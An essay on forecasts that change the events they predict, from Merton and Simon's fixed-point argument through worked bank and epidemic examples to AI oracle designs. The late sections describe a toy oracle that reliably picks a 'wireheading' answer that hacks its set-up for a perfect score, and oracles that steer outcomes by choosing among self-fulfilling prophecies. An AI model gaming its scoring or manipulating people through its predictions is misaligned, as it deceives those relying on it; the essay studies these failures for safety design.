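# Reporting how an outcome depends on the forecast: predictors as planning tools

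## When a forecast changes the event it forecasts

Some forecasts, unlike weather forecasts, influence the events they are about. A prediction that a bank will fail may lead depositors to withdraw their money, and a prediction of light traffic on a road may draw enough drivers to clog it. A forecast is *self-fulfilling* if announcing it helps make it true, and *self-defeating* if announcing it helps make it false. The sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 and illustrated it with a bank run of 1932. Machine-learning researchers use the broader term *performative prediction* for any prediction that influences the outcome it predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, describe a recommendation system that predicts a visitor will like a video and therefore displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch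 it.

When a forecast can change the event, the question "what will happen?" is incomplete, because the outcome depends partly on the answer that people hear. There may be one announcement that would come true if made, several, or none. Economists worked out the basic mathematics in 1954, using an election poll and a commodity price as examples. The same mathematics is now used in work on AI oracles, which are systems that only answer questions. It also underlies a proposal that a predictor should report the outcome that would follow each possible announcement, instead of a single number.

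### What Morgenstern thought impossible

Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, argued in a 1928 thesis that nobody could forecast the economy with economic theory and statistics, even in principle. According to *It Is “In Principle” Impossible to Use Economic Theory and Statistics* (2020), he thought economic data too uneven and the samples too small for statistical induction. He also argued that people act on a published forecast that carries authority, and their actions change the outcome. A forecaster who anticipates this can adjust the forecast in advance, but people then react to the adjusted forecast, so the forecaster has to adjust it again, with no obvious end. Morgenstern compared this to Sherlock Holmes's pursuit of Moriarty, where each man's best move depends on what the other expects him to do.

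In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) distinguished private predictions, which are never shared and so have no effect, from public predictions, which reach the people whose behaviour they concern. They asked whether, if a correct private prediction is possible, there can also be a public one that changes what people do and still comes true.

### The poll and the diagonal

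Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist, took up this question for elections in the same year. Voters who learn from a poll which candidate is ahead may move towards the leader (the *bandwagon effect*) or towards the candidate who trails (the *underdog effect*). Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, describe a literature divided on how strong both effects are. The survey experiment in *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?* found a bandwagon effect, strongest for parties gaining in the polls, and no underdog effect. Simon's argument requires only that the published number move the result in some regular way, even if both effects are small.

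In an invented race, a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a poll. Because of an underdog effect, she loses half a point for each percentage point the published forecast is above 50, and gains half a point for each point it is below. If the pollster publishes the private figure of 60%, she gets 55%. If the pollster foresees this and publishes 55%, she gets 57.5%. This is the start of Morgenstern's regress, but publishing 56⅔% ends it because she then gets 56⅔%.

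A graph helps show why such a number exists in general. The horizontal axis is the announced share p, from 0 to 1, and the vertical axis is the share that results, on the same scale. The curve plots the *response map*, the function f that gives the outcome f(p) that would follow each announcement p. Outcome and announcement are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. Wherever the curve meets the diagonal, f(p) = p, and the announcement comes true even though everybody has heard it. Such an announcement is called a *fixed point*, or a self-consistent forecast.

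In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's retelling of Simon's proof, a pencil that moves from the left edge of the square to the right edge without leaving the square or lifting off the paper must touch the diagonal. In symbols, let g(p) = f(p) − p. The vote share f(p) can't be negative, so g(0) is at least 0, and it can't exceed 1, so g(1) is at most 0. Since g is continuous, the intermediate value theorem implies that g(p) = 0 for some p from 0 to 1, and a forecast of that p is right.

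When a forecast consists of several numbers, such as the vote shares of five parties, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem also guarantees that at least one forecast matches the outcome it produces, provided the outcome depends continuously on the forecast. Under the theorem, every continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set into itself leaves at least one point where it was. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The possible divisions of a vote among five parties form a set that is closed, bounded and convex.

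### The price forecast

Grunberg and Modigliani modeled the market for an ordinary commodity. Growers decide how much to produce based on the price they expect, so a published forecast that shifts their expectations also changes supply, which changes the price. For example, a forecast of low prices can lead growers to switch to other crops, which raises the price. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, condenses their system of equations to p = R(P), where P is the published price, p is the price that results, and R is the response map. If R is continuous and bounded, some price P* satisfies R(P*) = P*. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that social prediction is hard mainly for the same reasons that private prediction is.

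This answers Morgenstern's argument from publication, but only by showing that a correct forecast can exist, and nobody may ever find it. His complaints about data still stand, and are if anything stronger, because the forecaster now needs more data. Palacio-Vera points out that finding P* requires knowing the whole of R, including how far the growers believe the forecast, and that each degree of belief has its own P*. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) extended the question to markets under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

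### Stable forecasts, rival forecasts and missing ones

A correct public forecast can exist even if repeated corrections never settle on it, so the 1954 result does not depend on convergence. The corrections do converge in the race above, where a pollster who keeps correcting publishes 60, 55, 57.5, 56.25 and so on, approaching 56⅔. The philosopher Roger Buck took this kind of convergence to be the condition for a correct public prediction, and Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, replied that he had misunderstood their theorem. Suppose the underdog effect is stronger: each point forecast above 50 lowers the candidate's result by 1.2 points, and each point below raises it by as much, up to the limit of 100%. The corrections then run 60, 48, 62.4, 45.1, 65.9, moving further apart each time, but a pollster who publishes 54.5% (exactly six elevenths) at the start will be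 right.

A fixed point is *stable* if a forecaster who starts close to it, and keeps replacing the announcement with the last outcome, ends up at it. It is *unstable* if the corrections wander off. The test is the steepness of the curve where it meets the diagonal: flatter than 45 degrees, whether rising or falling, makes the fixed point stable, and steeper makes it unstable. (Confusingly, machine-learning papers apply the phrase "performatively stable" to the counterpart of any fixed point, whether or not it passes this test.)

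A bandwagon can produce several fixed points. Suppose that, in a tighter race, announcing a share of 45% or less demoralises the candidate's supporters, and she gets 40%. Announcing 55% or more wins over undecided voters, and she gets 60%. Between 45% and 55%, the result rises in a straight line from 40% to 60%. The pollster then has three forecasts that would come true: 40%, 50% and 60%. The curve is flat at 40% and 60% but steep at 50%, which makes the tie unstable. If the pollster announces 52%, the result is 54%; announcing 54% gives 58%, and announcing 58% gives 60%, where the corrections stop. *Geometric vulnerability of democratic institutions against lobbying* (2017) finds the same pattern in a model of votes passed up through a hierarchy. Its fixed points are 0, one half and 1, only the middle one is unstable, and any initial majority grows towards 100% given enough levels.

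Underdog effects cannot produce more than one fixed point, because a continuous falling curve meets a rising diagonal only once. Weak effects of either kind cannot either. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, point out that exactly one fixed point exists if a change in the announcement always moves the outcome by less than some fixed fraction, below 1, of that change. Several fixed points require people who follow one another strongly. Palacio-Vera calls such people "trackers" and gives depositors in a bank run as an example. He contrasts them with "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a jam. In his model, when everybody is a tracker and believes the forecast, a correct public prediction is possible even where a correct private one is not.

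If the outcome jumps as the forecast changes, there can be no correct forecast. Suppose the candidate's supporters stay at home whenever a poll puts her above 50%, so that she gets 45%, and turn out in force whenever it puts her at 50% or less, so that she gets 55%. Every forecast up to 50% is then too low and every forecast above 50% is too high, so the curve jumps across the diagonal without touching it. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, maintained that at least one correct prediction exists in principle for most self-defeating predictions, but that depends on people not behaving like these supporters.

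### The quarrel over continuity

Critics also attacked the continuity assumption. In 1982 the Norwegian mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected that Simon was not justified in using continuous variables, and that mathematics alone cannot establish facts about society, even facts about what is possible. He added that the proof was redundant, since everyone knows from experience that a published election forecast can come true. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982), a companion attack in the journal *Inquiry*, argued that the real burden of Simon's proof was sociological, and that the effects of people's access to social knowledge are not a marginal irregularity. Simon published a reply in the same issue and returned to the subject fifteen years later in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997). In a 1998 letter to *Times Higher Education*, John D.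 Barrow repeated his claim that Brouwer's theorem does not apply to discrete things like choices, after a reviewer, Steven Durlauf, had told him that this missed the point.

The objection about discreteness is correct but matters little. Votes come in whole numbers, and a map from whole numbers to whole numbers need not have a fixed point. But if raising the announced total by one vote never changes the result by more than ten, the same crossing argument shows that some announcement comes within five votes of the result it produces, an error no pollster would mind. Aubert's point about mathematics and facts is stronger. Whether voters respond smoothly or in jumps is an empirical question, and the theorem only establishes what follows if they respond smoothly.

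### Finding the forecast without knowing the curve

The 1954 papers proved that a self-consistent forecast exists but gave no efficient way to find one. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, provides a method that also drops their continuity assumption. He considers many people, each with known features x (such as age or smoking history), a forecast p, and a bounded outcome y that may depend on x and p in any way. He requires the forecasts to satisfy a form of *calibration*, which means roughly that things forecast at 70% happen 70% of the time. Formally, the average of c(x, p)(y − p) must be close to zero for every function c in a chosen collection of tests. If the only test is the constant c = 1, forecasts and outcomes must agree on average. With richer collections, they must also agree within groups of people and levels of forecast.

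The method uses algorithms that stay calibrated even against an adversary who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome, so they also work for a population that reacts to forecasts. The forecaster runs one of these algorithms for n rounds, publishing forecasts and observing results, and saves the forecasting rule used in each round. For each new person, the forecaster picks one of the n rules at random and announces its forecast. Perdomo proves that the calibration error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, which is the best possible rate and the same as in ordinary learning, where forecasts don't affect outcomes.

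A forecaster can get around the missing fixed point by randomizing. If supporters stay home when the forecast is above 50%, a pollster could randomly announce 50% half the time and 50.1% the other half. The results would be 55% and 45% respectively, so announcements and outcomes would agree almost exactly on average, but every forecast would miss by about five points. Agreement on average is a weaker condition than f(p) = p. It also requires many rounds in which people respond to forecasts the same way, which may be possible with loan applicants or patients but not with a one-off election.

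Perdomo warns that calibrated forecasts can be worthless. Suppose half of the pupils who are told they have a 50% chance of graduating do graduate, and all of those who are told 100% do. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the first explains none of the variation between pupils. Perdomo proves that a forecast can pass every continuous test of calibration and still have the largest prediction error available.

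### One number from a whole curve

The 1954 method for choosing a forecast that will come true requires the forecaster to know what would happen after every possible announcement, while the public hears only one. Oesterheld and colleagues, who apply the set-up to AI, likewise assume that the expert knows f, the function from forecasts to outcomes, and that the person who asked for the forecast does not. If the curve meets the diagonal only once, only one forecast would come true, so a forecaster who insists on being right has to announce that one.

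In the bandwagon race, the outcome plotted against the forecast meets the diagonal three times, so three different forecasts would come true. If the pollster announces 40%, the candidate loses, and if he announces 60%, she wins. Both forecasts are accurate, so aiming for accuracy doesn't favour either. Voters see only the published number and a result that matches it, which gives them no hint that a different number would also have come true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to predict well: *learning*, which fits the forecast to existing conditions, and *steering*, which moves conditions to where the forecast does better. A pollster who announces 60% because he wants her to win is steering in a plainer sense, since he chooses his forecast for the outcome it will bring about. Even if he has no preference, he still has to publish one of the three numbers, and that number decides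 who wins.

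## Reporting the whole response map: a bank forecast worked through

If a pollster can publish only one number, and knows that any of three would come true if published, choosing the number decides the race. A predictor could avoid making that choice by reporting the whole response map and letting someone else choose what to announce. The idea is easiest to judge with examples small enough to write out in full. The bank and the epidemic below are fictitious, as are all their numbers.

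### The bank and its table

A regulator asks a predictor how likely a bank is to fail within the next year. Depositors will hear whatever the regulator announces. A low figure leaves them calm, while a high one can start a run on the bank. If p is the announced probability of failure, the probability that results is:

- f(p) = 0.1 for p up to 0.3
- f(p) = 0.1 + 2(p − 0.3) for p between 0.3 and 0.7
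- f(p) = 0.9 for p from 0.7 upwards

The philosopher van Basshuysen draws a similar curve in *Performative Power in Science*. In his version, the risk stays very low until the forecast passes a tipping point at about one half, then jumps to near certainty, because the bank has enough cash to pay some of its customers but not all of them at once. The curve here has a steep slope instead of a jump, so that it crosses the diagonal.

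To build the table, the regulator asks a long series of questions instead of one: how likely is failure if it announces 0%, if it announces 1%, and so on up to 100%. Whole percentages make 101 questions. One more concerns silence, and here the answer is 0.15, because rumours about the bank are already going round. The predictor gives the regulator the full list, with a mark beside each announcement that equals its own outcome. The regulator then decides what to tell the depositors, if anything. Every tenth row looks like this:

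| Regulator announces | Probability of failure that results | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.15 | – |
| 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **0.1** | **0.1** | **none** |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| **0.5** | **0.5** | **none** |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| **0.9** | **0.9** | **none** |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Three announcements would come true. On the sloping stretch the curve meets the diagonal where 0.1 + 2(p − 0.3) = p, which gives 0.5, and the flat stretches add 0.1 and 0.9. The fixed point at 0.5 is unstable, like the tie in the bandwagon race: a regulator that kept correcting its announcement would end at 0.1 if it started just below 0.5, and at 0.9 if it started just above. (An announcement is "true" here if it equals the probability that results from making it. The bank either fails or survives, so nobody could tell from this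 one bank whether 0.1 had been the right figure.)

Without the table, a regulator could arrive at 0.1 or 0.9 and never notice the other. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, a forum post from 2019, describes operators who repeat a question until the answer stops changing, with the predictor taking its own last answer into account each time. If the regulator did this and published each answer, starting with no published forecast, the answers would run 0.15, 0.1, 0.1. If a bad headline had first pushed the figure up to 0.52, they would climb to 0.9. Either way, the final number would look like a fact about the bank, even though it depended on the starting point.

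### Who has suggested something like it

Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, come close to this proposal. They start with the early warning systems that American school districts use to estimate each pupil's chance of graduating, so that staff can help those at risk. Their ideal predictor gives each pupil's probability of graduating under every forecast or decision the district might make. The same predictor would serve people with opposite aims. They could use it to choose the forecast with the lowest expected squared error if they want accuracy, or the one that makes graduation most likely if they want more graduates. Neither choice requires training a new predictor, and decision-makers can balance forecasting against steering the outcome "as they see fit".

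For the bank, the expected squared error of announcing p is f(p)(1 − f(p)) + (p − f(p))², where the first term comes from chance and the second from the gap between announcement and outcome. This error is 0.09 at p = 0.1, 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.09 again at p = 0.9. A regulator that cared only about accuracy would therefore rate a fairly safe bank and an almost certain failure equally. One that cared only about the bank's survival would be indifferent between all announcements up to 0.3. A regulator that cared about both would have a single best announcement, 0.1.

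The full map may be too complicated to learn, or even to write down, and Kim and Perdomo don't claim that anyone can learn it. They prove that a simpler substitute, a *performative omnipredictor*, can be learned. It leads to near-optimal decisions, compared with a given class of decision rules, for every aim on a list drawn up beforehand. Training it requires data in which somebody assigned the decisions at random. A school district might conceivably arrange that, but no regulator will announce random failure probabilities for banks. The guarantee also covers only the decisions, not the individual entries, so the substitute could be wrong about many announcements and still work for every aim on the list. It might work badly for other aims.

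The 2019 forum post has a rougher version. It recommends asking what would happen if everybody ignored the prediction and took no action, and then asking again for each action under consideration. The resulting table has a row for no action and a row for each action considered, instead of a row for each announcement.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, rejects a similar-sounding report in which an oracle lists every outcome that any of its answers might bring about. This involves no choice, but Heitzig calls it useless because the list is usually very wide and announcing it doesn't reproduce it. For the bank, the list would be "anything from 0.1 to 0.9". His objection to the width doesn't apply to the table, because the table pairs each outcome with the announcement that leads to it, and the regulator needs that pairing.

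### A warning that cannot come true

Suppose a health authority asks how likely an epidemic is to overwhelm the hospitals. People ignore a forecast below 0.5 but take precautions if they hear one of 0.5 or higher, so f(p) = 0.9 for p < 0.5 and f(p) = 0.2 for p ≥ 0.5. If the authority says nothing, people carry on as usual and the probability is 0.9.

This map has no fixed point. Every announcement below 0.5 is too low by more than 0.4, and every announcement of 0.5 or more is too high by at least 0.3. A predictor that must give one true number therefore can't give any. The full table can still be reported, because each row has a definite outcome. But every row that leads to 0.2 contains a false announcement. The closest is 0.5, which is too high by 0.3.

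Choosing the announcement with the smallest error produces the better outcome here only because of where people's threshold lies. If they took precautions only when the forecast was 0.6 or higher, announcing 0.6 would miss by 0.4, while announcing 0.59 would miss by 0.31. A forecaster who minimized error would then announce 0.59, nobody would take precautions, and the hospitals would probably fill up.

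The Covid-19 pandemic was a real counterpart, though without such tidy thresholds. In *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic*, van Basshuysen, White, Khosrowi and Frisch (2021) examine how a model from Imperial College London may have influenced scientific advice, policy and individual behaviour. They argue that such influence can make a model's predictions inaccurate, but that changing the course of the epidemic can still count as a success. Ortmann (2025) reports in *Performative Paternalism* that many models predicted exponential growth where cases often grew only linearly, and that one comparison of the models attributed the difference largely to people changing their behaviour after hearing the predictions. None of this shows that the modellers exaggerated on purpose, but a forecaster who had the table for the epidemic warning would have to decide whether to do so.

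### True announcements, useful falsehoods and silence

A user with the table can make a true announcement, make a false one for its effect, or say nothing. In the bank case, a regulator that wants the bank to survive has no reason to lie, because the true announcement, 0.1, leads to the lowest risk available, and falsely announcing zero would not lower the risk further. In the epidemic case, no announcement is true, and only a false one prevents the likely disaster.

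An accurate announcement may exist and still lead to the worst outcome. In *Predicting perverse donors*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a donor who can give up to £2,000,000 asks a charity to predict the gift, and then gives £1 less than the prediction. The only accurate prediction is £0, which earns the charity nothing. A prediction of £2,000,000 is wrong by £1 and brings in £1,999,999. One commenter asked what makes the charity's number a prediction rather than a statement of what it would like to receive. The same question arises whenever a user picks a row for its outcome. If a regulator announces 0.1 because it wants the bank to survive, the forecast is correct, but the regulator is also using it to influence depositors, who hear only the forecast.

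Silence needs its own row because it has an outcome too. Heitzig also treats a refusal to answer as an input to the map, which gives a baseline without information. In the bank case, silence (0.15) is slightly worse than the true announcement of 0.1 and much better than the other two true announcements. Ortmann describes an economist who expects a bank run and keeps the prediction to himself to prevent it. Ortmann counts this as manipulation, along with publishing a forecast for its effect. A regulator that has seen the table is in the economist's position, because it knows what its silence will do and can no longer treat silence as a way of not intervening.

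The health authority might also avoid the lie by telling the public, instead of giving a number, that the hospitals will probably cope if people take precautions and probably won't if they don't. A doctor does much the same when telling a patient "if you live healthier, you will live longer", an example Ortmann takes from van Basshuysen and his co-authors. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) applies the idea to Covid-19 by forecasting cases separately with and without social distancing. Such forecasts can be true where no single number is. But the table doesn't show how people would respond to a conditional forecast, so the authority doesn't know whether people who act on a warning of 50% would also act on a conditional one.

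### The argument and what it assumes

The case for reporting the table has three premises and a conclusion.

1. When several announcements would come true, or none would, a predictor that reports one number needs a selection rule to pick it.
2. For a fixed question, a complete table contains every announcement and its outcome, so a predictor that reports the table has nothing to pick.
3. Somebody must still make an announcement or stay silent, and the user who holds the table is the one who does.
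4. So the selection passes from the predictor to the user.

An oracle that reports a single number needs a rule for choosing it when the map has several fixed points. Heitzig imagines a start-up founder who asks an oracle about her chances, and announcing 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would each come true. The oracle's choice among them affects her company, but her question gives no basis for making it. Grading the oracle on accuracy doesn't remove the problem. Squared error leaves a tie in the bank case, and Oesterheld and colleagues show that the report with the best expected score is generally not a fixed point.

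But a predictor that follows a selection rule isn't necessarily steering. If the engineers write the rule in advance, say "report the lowest fixed point", they have made the choice, perhaps without knowing which banks it would affect, and the predictor has no discretion. Heitzig also favours an advance rule, though a different one. Where the map has only one fixed point, a predictor that must tell the truth has no choice either, but somebody has already decided that truth comes first, and in the donor's case that decision costs the charity almost two million pounds.

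The premise that a complete table leaves nothing to pick rests on further assumptions. It takes the question as given, although somebody chose to ask about failure within a year. A table of depositors' losses might favour a different announcement, because a reassuring figure can keep a weak bank open, and the bank may then lose more of their money before it closes. The premise also takes the set of announcements as given. Whole percentages make 101 rows, but if the regulator can also choose the wording, the spokesman and the hour, no table can list every option, and a predictor that searches the options and shows only some of them is selecting again. Finally, each row needs one right answer, which the predictor must know and report honestly. The regulator will make only one announcement, so nobody will see what the others would have led to.

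The selection passes to the user only if the user controls what the audience hears and actually chooses. If the regulator's staff always announce the lowest marked row without reading the rest, the choice lies with whoever decided how to mark the table, much as it would with a predictor that reported one number.

### Whose decision it becomes

When the regulator sees the table in private, it is the user and the depositors are the audience. It can publish 0.1, publish 0.9 or say nothing, and its choice largely determines whether the bank survives. If it publishes 0.1, the depositors hear only "10%". They are then in the same position as the voters who heard one poll, except that a public body rather than the forecaster chose the number.

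If the depositors see the table themselves, they are both user and audience, but no depositor gets to pick a row. Each decides only whether to withdraw her own money, and her best decision depends on what the others do. The table shows her that the bank is fairly safe if most people stay calm and almost certain to fail if they don't, but it gives her no way to keep them calm. Publishing the whole table also has its own effect on the outcome, which none of the rows shows. In Heitzig's start-up example, a founder who hears the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9 ends up with a chance of about 0.41, which isn't a fixed point.

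So only a user who can act as a single body and give the audience a single message gets the whole choice. Depositors could share in the choice if representatives saw the table in a closed session and instructed the regulator, or if the regulator had to release the table a year later. Both arrangements keep the table from most depositors while the announcement still matters. Depositors who knew of the arrangement might also trust the announced figure less, which would change the map for the next bank.

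The main reason for the transfer is accountability. A regulator that receives only 0.9 can announce it, watch the bank collapse, and say that it only passed on the forecast. If it had the table, the record shows that it could have announced 0.1 and been equally accurate, and a parliament or a court can ask why it chose 0.9. The regulator may have had a good reason, such as limiting losses at a bank that was past saving, but it would have to state that reason.

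Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard, who criticise steering by forecast, give another reason to move the choice away from the forecaster, though they were not writing about response maps. Ortmann reports that they want scientists to supply predictions, explanations and counterfactuals, and to leave society to weigh the advantages and disadvantages. A response map is a list of counterfactuals. Ortmann adds that some bodies may have a licence that scientists lack, and that a central bank may have the right, or even the duty, to issue predictions that hold inflation expectations in place. Moving the choice from a forecaster to such a body gives it to someone with a mandate to make it.

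However, a mandate over banks doesn't obviously include a mandate to manage what depositors believe, and the table in effect shows the regulator how to do that. Van Basshuysen measures a forecast's *performative power* by how far the outcomes lie from those that would follow if nobody issued it. Averaged over all announcements from 0 to 1, the bank's probability of failure differs by about 0.38 from its level when the regulator says nothing. If depositors ignored the regulator, the figure would be zero and there would be no power to transfer. The more the choice of announcement matters, the more power the regulator gains over depositors.

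Van Basshuysen objects to such power only when it exceeds the quality of the forecast behind it. His example is the finding by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff that growth turns negative when public debt exceeds 90% of GDP. Governments cited it to justify austerity before a graduate student and his co-authors found a spreadsheet error and other flaws. A wrong table used by a trusted regulator could do similar harm. Van Basshuysen would hold scientists accountable for the quality of what they publish but spread responsibility for its power more widely through society. In the bank case, the forecaster can likewise be held accountable for the table's quality, but responsibility for its power isn't widely shared if the only other person involved is one regulator.

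Deception is the more serious worry. Ortmann lists four wrongs in steering people by forecast: hiding that one is trying to influence them as well as inform them, taking a role one has no authority to take, misdescribing the thing forecast, and imposing an outcome on people who disagree about it. A regulator with a clear mandate that announces 0.1 avoids the second and third wrongs but still hides its attempt to influence people. A health authority that announces 0.5, knowing that the true figure will be 0.2, also misdescribes the risk and overrides people who think the drawbacks of the precautions outweigh the benefits. Winsberg and Harvard make this complaint about worst-case scenarios, arguing that whoever publishes them to change behaviour has already decided how to weigh the drawbacks against the benefits.

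Ortmann thinks that leaving the choice to politicians doesn't remove the difficulty either. Some modellers build people's reactions into the model and let political actors decide which outcome to pursue, which is close to handing over the table. He argues that this is not enough to avoid paternalism, in practice or in principle, and defends some paternalistic choices as inescapable. Khosrowi (2023), in *Managing Performative Models*, also finds modelling the reaction not fully convincing as an answer. Their objections are weaker against the more modest claim that the table shows the user a choice a single number would have hidden. They do count against the idea that the choice raises no ethical problem once the predictor has passed it on.

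Useful false forecasts may also lose their effect. Ortmann notes that a model that keeps overestimating infections comes to look pessimistic, and its promoters untrustworthy. If the public discovers that the authority announced 50% only to influence them, they may ignore the same warning next time, and announcing 50% will then lead to 0.9 instead of the 0.2 listed in that row.

A law could allow users to announce only marked rows. This would work reasonably well for the bank because it rules out every lie and keeps the best outcome, though the regulator could still choose between 0.1 and 0.9. The charity with the perverse donor would have to predict that it will receive nothing, and then receive nothing, or refuse to predict. The health authority would have no marked row to announce, so it would have to stay silent, with a 90% chance that the epidemic overwhelms the hospitals.

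## Oracle designs that return a single number

An oracle that returns a single number follows some selection rule, even if nobody wrote it down. Stuart Armstrong compared four designs in a toy model where the prediction affects the quantity it predicts. One of them, the counterfactual oracle, originally relied on a reward function. In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, Armstrong (2019) showed that it could be a plain sequence predictor instead, and the toy model treats all four designs as sequence predictors.

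### A prediction that moves its own target

In each round the oracle announces a number x between −5 and 5 and then observes a number y, which depends on x and on chance. Its loss is the squared error, (x − y)². The average outcome after announcing x is:

- f(x) = 2x + 2 for x up to −1
- f(x) = x + 1 for x between −1 and 1
- f(x) = −x²/2 + 19x/6 − 2/3 for x from 1 upwards

The outcome includes normally distributed noise. The noise's standard deviation is 0 when x is at most −2.5, 1 when x is between −2.5 and 1, and equal to x when x is above 1. As in the bank example, the expected loss is the squared gap, (x − f(x))², plus a part due to chance, which here is the variance of the noise.

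The curve meets the diagonal at −2 and at 4. There is no gap at either point, so the loss comes only from noise and is 1 at −2 and 16 at 4. Announcing −2.5 gives an outcome of exactly −3. That forecast is wrong by half a point, but its loss is only 0.25 because there is no noise. So squared error already favours a slightly false forecast of a certain outcome over a true forecast of a noisy one.

Armstrong also put a trap in a tiny interval around 2.5, where the formulas above don't apply and the loss falls to zero. The trap represents *wireheading*, AI researchers' term for getting a perfect score by hacking the set-up or tricking the people involved.

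### What the four designs announce

The *deluded* oracle assumes its predictions have no effect on y. It starts with a random number and then announces the average of all outcomes so far. Armstrong ran it 1,000 times for 10,000 rounds each. It settled at 4 in 69.3% of the runs and at the lower limit, −5, in the other 30.7%. The fixed point at −2 is unstable and the one at 4 is stable, so an oracle that starts below −2 drifts down to the limit, while one that starts above −2 drifts to 4. Three tenths of the range lies below −2, which roughly matches the share of runs that ended at the limit. The oracle's final loss, 16 or 9, was higher than its loss in the early rounds.

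The *low-bandwidth* oracle takes its influence into account, but it can announce only whole numbers from −5 to 5. It spends 1,000 rounds trying each in turn, then sticks with the one that had the lowest average loss. It chose −2 in 50.3% of runs and −3 in 49.7%. Both have an expected loss of 1, which comes from noise at −2 and from a one-point gap between announcement and outcome at −3. The choice therefore depends on whether the noise in the trials of −2 was smaller or larger than average. In about half the runs, the oracle settles on a false announcement even though a true one has the same expected loss.

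The *high-bandwidth* oracle works the same way but has 101 options, in steps of a tenth. Its list includes −2.5, the best legitimate answer, but also 2.5, which it always announces after the trials. Low bandwidth is meant to limit manipulation by giving the oracle only a short list of answers. This works in the toy model because the short list contains only whole numbers, which excludes 2.5. In practice, someone would have to draw up the list without knowing which answers to exclude.

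The *counterfactual* oracle separates the number it reports from the number the world hears. In each round there is a one in ten chance that the report is erased and the world hears 0 instead. Armstrong grades the oracle on those rounds only. Its report can't affect the outcome in them, so the best it can do is estimate the average outcome after an announcement of 0, which is 1. Its reports soon settle there. Reporting 2.5 gains it nothing, because the trick works only if somebody hears the number. (This assumes that the oracle minimises its loss in each round separately, with no regard for later ones.)

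The counterfactual oracle's answer of 1 is correct for the case when nobody hears it. In the nine rounds out of ten when people hear it, the average outcome is f(1) = 2. For the bank in the earlier example, a counterfactual oracle would report 0.15, the probability of failure if the regulator says nothing. If the regulator published that figure, the probability would fall to 0.1. In effect, this design avoids choosing among fixed points by always reporting the response map's row for no forecast, so its user has to remember that the number describes that case.

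### When erased answers leak

Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein describe how this can fail outside a toy example. People who don't get an answer they need are likely to ask again in other words. If they read the second answer, it affects the outcome that the trainers use to grade the first.

Other oracles cause the same problem. Suppose two companies each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts a world in which nobody reads its own forecast but people read the other's. If either forecast isn't a fixed point, the other oracle predicts the reaction to it, and the forecasts stop changing only at a fixed point. Erasing one oracle's forecast therefore makes little difference when people can read a similar one from another oracle.

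One could ask instead about a world in which nobody can build oracles, but that world may be too unlike ours for the answer to be useful, and nobody can observe it to grade the forecast. Rubi and Johannes also suggest asking what would happen if the oracle were replaced with a simpler one that gives out a fixed set of probabilities. The answer would be a different row of the response map. This question stays close to the real world, but somebody has to choose the probabilities.

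### A handle on the world

A story by the AI safety researcher Abram Demski about a fictional prediction machine, the Predict-O-Matic, started an argument about whether such a machine would make self-fulfilling prophecies. Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that by default it would not, because it would treat itself as one more object in the world and couldn't know its own prediction while still working it out. He offered a prize for good objections.

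Demski replied in a comment under Maxwell's post that the key question is whether the system explicitly makes its prediction into a fixed point. If it does, it has "handles" on the world, because it can select which self-fulfilling prophecy comes true. The designers then have to deal with that choice, even if they only leave it to chance. A system that doesn't look for fixed points has no such handles, but it may still drift into a fixed point, or it may keep giving inconsistent answers forever.

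Demski thought the line between the two kinds of system was blurry. He imagined a person who often asks the machine to predict what he will do, and who tends to follow the prediction if he can see how. His behaviour becomes a little more regular, the machine learns the new pattern, and its next predictions make him more regular still. Over time, his behaviour and the predictions reach a fixed point, though neither he nor the machine was set up to find one. If the machine learns to anticipate this process, it does part of the search for the fixed point itself.

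If a system has a way to select among fixed points, the obvious improvement on leaving the choice to chance is to have it pick the one that is best for people. But then, as Rubi and Johannes point out, its designers have to give it the right idea of what is best. They would face the same problem with an AI that acts in the world, and avoiding that problem was a reason to build an oracle.

### Why a proper score rewards false forecasts

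Another design rewards the oracle for accuracy, but this doesn't guarantee honesty when forecasts affect outcomes. A scoring rule is *proper* if an honest forecast maximises the expected score when forecasts can't affect outcomes, and *strictly proper* if only an honest forecast does. Oesterheld and colleagues show that once forecasts do affect outcomes, for every strictly proper rule there are response maps with exactly one fixed point where some other report scores better than the fixed point. They also show that if a smooth response map is drawn at random, under fairly mild conditions, the best report is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside reports that give some outcome a probability of zero.

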